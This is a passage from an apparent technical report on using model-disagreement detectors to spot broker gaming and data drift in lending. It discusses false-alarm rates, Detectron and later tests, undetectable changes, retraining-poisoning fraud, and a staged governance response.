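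Ignoring this ordinary variation can make an alarm useless. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) set alarm limits on shuffled data, aiming for false alarms in 5 per cent of runs. On two data streams in their original time order, the detectors raised false alarms in 68 to 99 per cent of runs. Setting the limits on data in time order eliminated the false alarms, but the detectors then missed almost all of the changes they were meant to find. The experiment did not test silent detectors, but a silent detector with limits set on shuffled data has the same weakness.

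The lender can detect smaller campaigns by averaging over several weeks. If the weeks vary independently, a four-week average has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and a campaign that lasts all four weeks raises the average by 3.5 standard deviations. Averaging doesn't help the lender tell a campaign from a recession, which also raises the rate in all four weeks.

Looking at brokers one by one can help much more. If all 200 false applications come from a broker who sends 400 a week, disagreements on that broker's applications jump from 32 to 136. However, a lender that watches 50 brokers, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of a false alarm each week, will get at least one false alarm in 64 per cent of weeks, so it needs a stricter limit for each broker than for the total.

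### How often an alarm means gaming

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if gaming is rare. Suppose a campaign starts in 1 per cent of weeks, and the detector raises an alarm in 80 per cent of those weeks and a false alarm in 2 per cent of the others. Over 10,000 weeks, it would raise 80 true alarms and 198 false ones, so only 29 per cent of its alarms would be true.

| Assumption changed | Chance that an alarm means gaming |
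|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| Campaigns start in 5% of weeks | 68% |
| Campaigns start in 0.2% of weeks | 7% |
| False alarms in 0.5% of weeks | 62% |
| The detector catches 40% of campaigns | 17% |

The 80 per cent detection rate is optimistic for the campaign in the example. With a weekly standard deviation of 0.6 points, the limit that gives a 2 per cent false alarm rate is about 9.23 per cent. A campaign that raises the rate to 9.04 per cent would cross that limit only about 37 per cent of the time, and 16 per cent of alarms would then be due to gaming. A campaign would have to affect about 3.3 per cent of applications to have an 80 per cent chance of triggering an alarm.

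A 29 per cent chance of gaming is still far higher than the 1 per cent before the alarm. It justifies a few hundred income checks, but not an accusation against a broker.

A second alarm the next week rules out a one-week accident, but how much it raises the chance of gaming depends on how long the causes of false alarms last. If the campaign continues and false alarms in different weeks are independent, the second alarm is 40 times as likely under gaming as without it (0.80 / 0.02), and the chance of gaming rises from 29 to 94 per cent. But many causes of false alarms, such as a recession or an unrepaired feed, last longer than a week. If a false alarm has a 70 per cent chance of recurring the following week, the second alarm is only 1.14 times as likely under gaming (0.80 / 0.70), and the chance rises to just 32 per cent.

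The way the alarm is calculated can also cause a repeat alarm. If the lender uses Predict-Detect's running average with *N* at 10,000, cases from before the current week still make up 37 per cent of the average, so one bad week can trigger two alarms. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) treats detection after an earlier detection as a separate problem. The researchers work at American Express, so card issuers evidently face this question too.

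### Detectron and later disagreement tests

Researchers have tested whether disagreement can reveal a failing model, but mostly on medical data and images, with nobody trying to evade the test. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces the best-known method, Detectron, which is designed to work with as few as ten new cases.

Detectron takes the model in use, its labelled training data and a small batch of new, unlabelled cases. It trains a second model of the same type to classify the training data correctly but disagree with the original on the new cases. This is hard when the new cases resemble the training data, because what the second model learns from that data also applies to them. When the new cases are unfamiliar, the training data do little to constrain the second model's answers on them, so it can easily change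 them.

Detectron gives each new case a weight of 1 / (*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of new cases, to keep accuracy the priority. With 20 new cases, disagreeing on all of them counts for 20/21, slightly less than getting one more training case right. Detectron trains up to five models in turn, each on the new cases where none of the earlier ones disagreed, and records the share on which at least one model disagreed. It then repeats the procedure 100 times on batches of old cases that the original model has not seen. Detectron raises an alarm if the share for the new batch is above the 95th percentile of these results.

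Ginsberg and colleagues also tried a version that measures entropy, which is how uncertain the group of models is about each case. The table shows how often each version detected a real change when the false-alarm rate was 5 per cent.

| Data | New cases | Disagreement | Entropy | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 10 | 37% | 35% | 33% |
| Everyday photographs | 50 | 83% | 92% | 74% |
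| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 10 | 97% | 97% | 42% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 50 | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| Heart patients in other health systems | 10 | 24% | 45% | 15% |
| Heart patients in other health systems | 50 | 82% | 100% | 98% |

These were the best results of their time for very small batches. Ginsberg and colleagues also found that the more cases with disagreement they removed, the more accurate the original model was on the rest, so the disagreements did help locate its mistakes. But all three changes had made the original model worse, so the results don't show whether Detectron would raise an alarm after a harmless change.

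Ginsberg and colleagues trained a model on photographs of light-skinned celebrities, and Detectron quickly raised an alarm when it received photographs of people with darker skin. The alarm was correct, because the training data did not include these people. But they had done nothing wrong, and an organisation that responded by refusing to serve them would treat them unfairly. A lender that gets an alarm after opening in a new area should consider whether its own data is the problem.

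Later work has focused on harmless changes. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, argue that earlier disagreement tests offered no guarantee against alarms on such changes. Their method, D3M, draws many slightly different versions of the model's last layer and records the largest disagreement between any of them and the original, without training new models after deployment. They tested it on a model that predicts deaths within 14 days from hospital data. When the model was trained on records from before 2018, it stayed about as accurate on later records, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added patients of other ages, its accuracy fell and D3M detected the change.

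D3M's detection rates were close to Detectron's on photographs and tissue slides, but varied widely between runs on the heart data. The comparison probably favours D3M, because D3M was allowed a 10 per cent false alarm rate, while Detectron's figures match those originally reported for a 5 per cent rate.

The type of model also matters. Sá Neves, Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles*, tested a related method on artificial data streams. It worked fairly well with neural networks, but with decision trees that grow as new data arrive, it was usually late and often wrong. On one stream with sudden changes, the method needed an average of 2,000 cases to detect a change with trees and gave 18 false alarms. With neural networks, it needed 490 cases and gave no false alarms. Sá Neves and colleagues attribute this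 to the trees' rigidity, because the trees learn mainly by adding branches and rarely revise old ones. Detectron did work with trees on the heart data, but it trained new trees for each test.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to models that can predict from a new table of data without retraining. Its test, CALD, makes the model disagree with itself on new cases and measures how well it still classifies a fixed set of old ones. Classifying the old cases correctly is easier when the new cases are unfamiliar, so an unusually small error on the old cases triggers the alarm. Across 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other methods at detecting harmful changes and had the best balance between detecting them and raising false alarms on harmless ones.

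CALD's mathematical guarantees are limited. With a target of 5 per cent false alarms and 100 reference batches, the true rate is at most about 6 per cent, as long as new cases come from the same population as the old ones. The guarantee does not cover harmless changes in the population. The proof that CALD detects harmful changes applies only to very large ones, and its main condition failed on all ten datasets where the researchers checked it.

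All these methods build their disagreeing models from the new cases or from the model in use. A silent detector is fixed in advance and uses different features, so this research supports it only indirectly. The research does show that disagreement can provide information about errors, and that the hard part is separating harmful changes from harmless ones.

### Changes that raise no alarm

Gaming may grow without making the models disagree more often. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) notes that comparing models fails when they all degrade in the same way. If brokers supply forged bank statements to match the false incomes, both models accept the applications and the disagreement rate stays at 8 per cent. The rate could fall if the forgeries are more consistent than honest people's paperwork.

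Gaming that grows slowly can also become part of the normal range. Suppose the lender compares each week with the average of the previous 26, and gaming raises the disagreement rate by 0.05 points a week. The average stays about 0.7 points below the current rate, well short of the 1.23 points needed for an alarm. After a year, the rate has risen from 8 to 10.6 per cent, which would mean that about 5 per cent of applications are false. There has probably been no alarm that anyone took seriously. With a fixed baseline of 8 per cent, the rate would have reached the alarm limit after about 25 weeks.

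A fixed baseline can raise false alarms, because honest applicants change too. Solozobov tested several monitors on 1.37 million loans that the American company Lending Club made over 11 years. In later years, ordinary change alone pushed his combined warning score to its maximum. The lender can keep both baselines and investigate if their results start to differ, even when neither raises an alarm.

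A silent detector cannot detect a change that affects only outcomes. Both models calculate their answers from the features, so if people with the same features start to default more often, neither the models' answers nor their disagreement rate changes. When Solozobov changed the loan outcomes in his data and left the features alone, his monitors registered exactly zero difference. Their design guarantees this result on any dataset. In the subprime market that Rajan and colleagues studied, a silent detector could have picked up the change only from its traces in the recorded data, such as interest rates.

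*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) makes a similar point about attackers, who can evade detectors that don't use labels by changing how they commit fraud while keeping the distribution of features the same. This is harder than it sounds against a silent detector, because the attackers have to preserve the combinations of features as well as each feature's average, including those of hidden features.

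Labels can reveal changes in outcomes, but only after they arrive. *What Changed?* (2026) measured the resulting delay in a simulated stream. Its method detected a change in outcomes after 1,300 cases when labels were immediate, 2,300 when they came 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 when they came 2,000 cases late.

Even with labels, the overall error rate can stay the same when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. Suppose a lender accepts two equally large groups, whose default rates are 4 and 8 per cent. If the rates swap, the lender makes as many mistakes as before, but its prices are now wrong for both groups. *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (Zhang, Bui and Apley, 2022) describes a method that avoids this problem by tracking how each labelled case would change the model's parameters if the model were trained on it.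 While the model is right, these changes cancel out on average. If they start to point in one direction, the relationship has changed, and the parameters involved show where. The paper illustrates the method with credit data from the subprime crisis.

### Attackers who fake drift

An attacker may want the alarm to go off, because if the organisation responds by retraining, the attacker can try to influence what the new model learns. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* calls such attacks poisoning and warns that they also make detectors that use labels unreliable when the labels arrive late.

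Suppose a group of fraudsters takes out 300 small loans, using applications with high stated incomes and very short payment records. The two models give conflicting predictions for most of them, and the lender investigates. The fraudsters repay all 300 loans, paying 100 in interest on each. The lender concludes that such applicants are safe and retrains the decision model to accept them for larger loans. The fraudsters then take out 300 loans of 5,000 each and disappear with 1.5 million, having paid 30,000 in interest on the small loans.

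Faked cases can also hide a real change. If half of a new kind of fraud is labelled legitimate in the training data, because nobody complained or because the fraudsters controlled both sides of the payment, retraining may leave the model no better at recognising it. Scattered false cases mostly slow the model's adaptation, but a large group of similar ones can teach it a pattern that doesn't exist among honest customers. Filters that look for isolated outliers will miss such a group because its members resemble each other.

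Ordinary drift detectors give little protection because they measure how different new cases are, not who sent them or why. But if the lender distrusted everything new, it would never learn about graduates, new towns or recessions. It can instead limit how much of the new training data comes from any one broker, and check that the retrained model still works on old cases whose outcomes it trusts. It should also wait longer before relying on good outcomes from small loans. Most importantly, it should never let an alarm start retraining automatically.

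### The order of response

The cheapest checks should come first, and the lender should change the decision model only after it has evidence from outside both models.

| Step | Who decides | What they need before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Check the data feed and recent model changes | The detector's owner, with data engineers | Proof that both models received complete data and still work as before |
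| Get labels for random and disagreeing cases | The head of audit or investigations | Enough checked cases to separate gaming from other causes |
| Estimate the loss | The manager responsible for credit or fraud losses | A range for the cost of waiting and the cost of acting |
| Change the decision model | A risk committee, on a proposal from the modelling team | An independent test of the change |
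| Replace the detector if its signal has been used | The detector's owner and a senior risk officer | A judgement on what outsiders or developers have learned |

The owner can check both models by keeping 1,000 old cases and running them through again. If the disagreements differ from the stored results, somebody has changed a model or its software. If they match, the owner looks for missing or repeated values in the new data. These checks take hours and would catch many false alarms before anyone suspects a customer.

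Next, the lender needs labels for two samples, one drawn from the applications on which the models disagree and one drawn at random from all applications. In the campaign described earlier, 120 of the 904 disagreeing applications have false incomes, so checking 100 of them would find about 13. Checking 100 applications at random would find about two. The lender can quickly learn from the disagreeing sample what kind of gaming is going on, but that sample excludes the other 80 false applications, on which the models agree, so the lender needs the random sample to estimate the total. It also needs results from a normal period for comparison, because some disagreeing applications contain false incomes even then.

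The modelling team shouldn't choose the cases. The people who check incomes shouldn't know which sample a case came from, because they might otherwise look harder at cases the detector rejected.

A loss estimate can prevent an expensive overreaction. Suppose each false application costs the lender 1,000 on average and each honest one earns it 300. The campaign would cost 200,000 a week. If the decision model had accepted all 904 disagreeing applications, refusing them would save 120,000 but lose 235,200 from honest borrowers. Checking their incomes at 60 each would cost 54,240 and save the same 120,000. Checking is clearly better, even before considering what the brokers would learn about the detector from refusals.

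Solozobov proposes a scale of responses based on how serious the problem is: more manual review, a more cautious lending policy, a review by the model committee or a return to an earlier model. For the campaign, the lender could first require payslips from the brokers involved, which needs no new model. If false incomes have spread to many brokers, it may have to give stated income less weight or retrain. Card fraud moves too fast to wait for a committee, so an issuer should agree in advance which temporary blocks the fraud manager can impose alone and when they expire.

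Nguyen and colleagues, who developed D3M, suggest that hospitals log alerts and have data stewards or a governance committee review them periodically. A lender should do the same and record false alarms as carefully as true ones. After a few years, it can replace the assumed 2 per cent false-alarm rate with the rate it has observed.

Any change to the decision model also changes how often it normally disagrees with the detector, so the owner has to measure the normal range again. If the response has revealed the detector's features, as the previous section described, the owner should bring in the spare detector instead.
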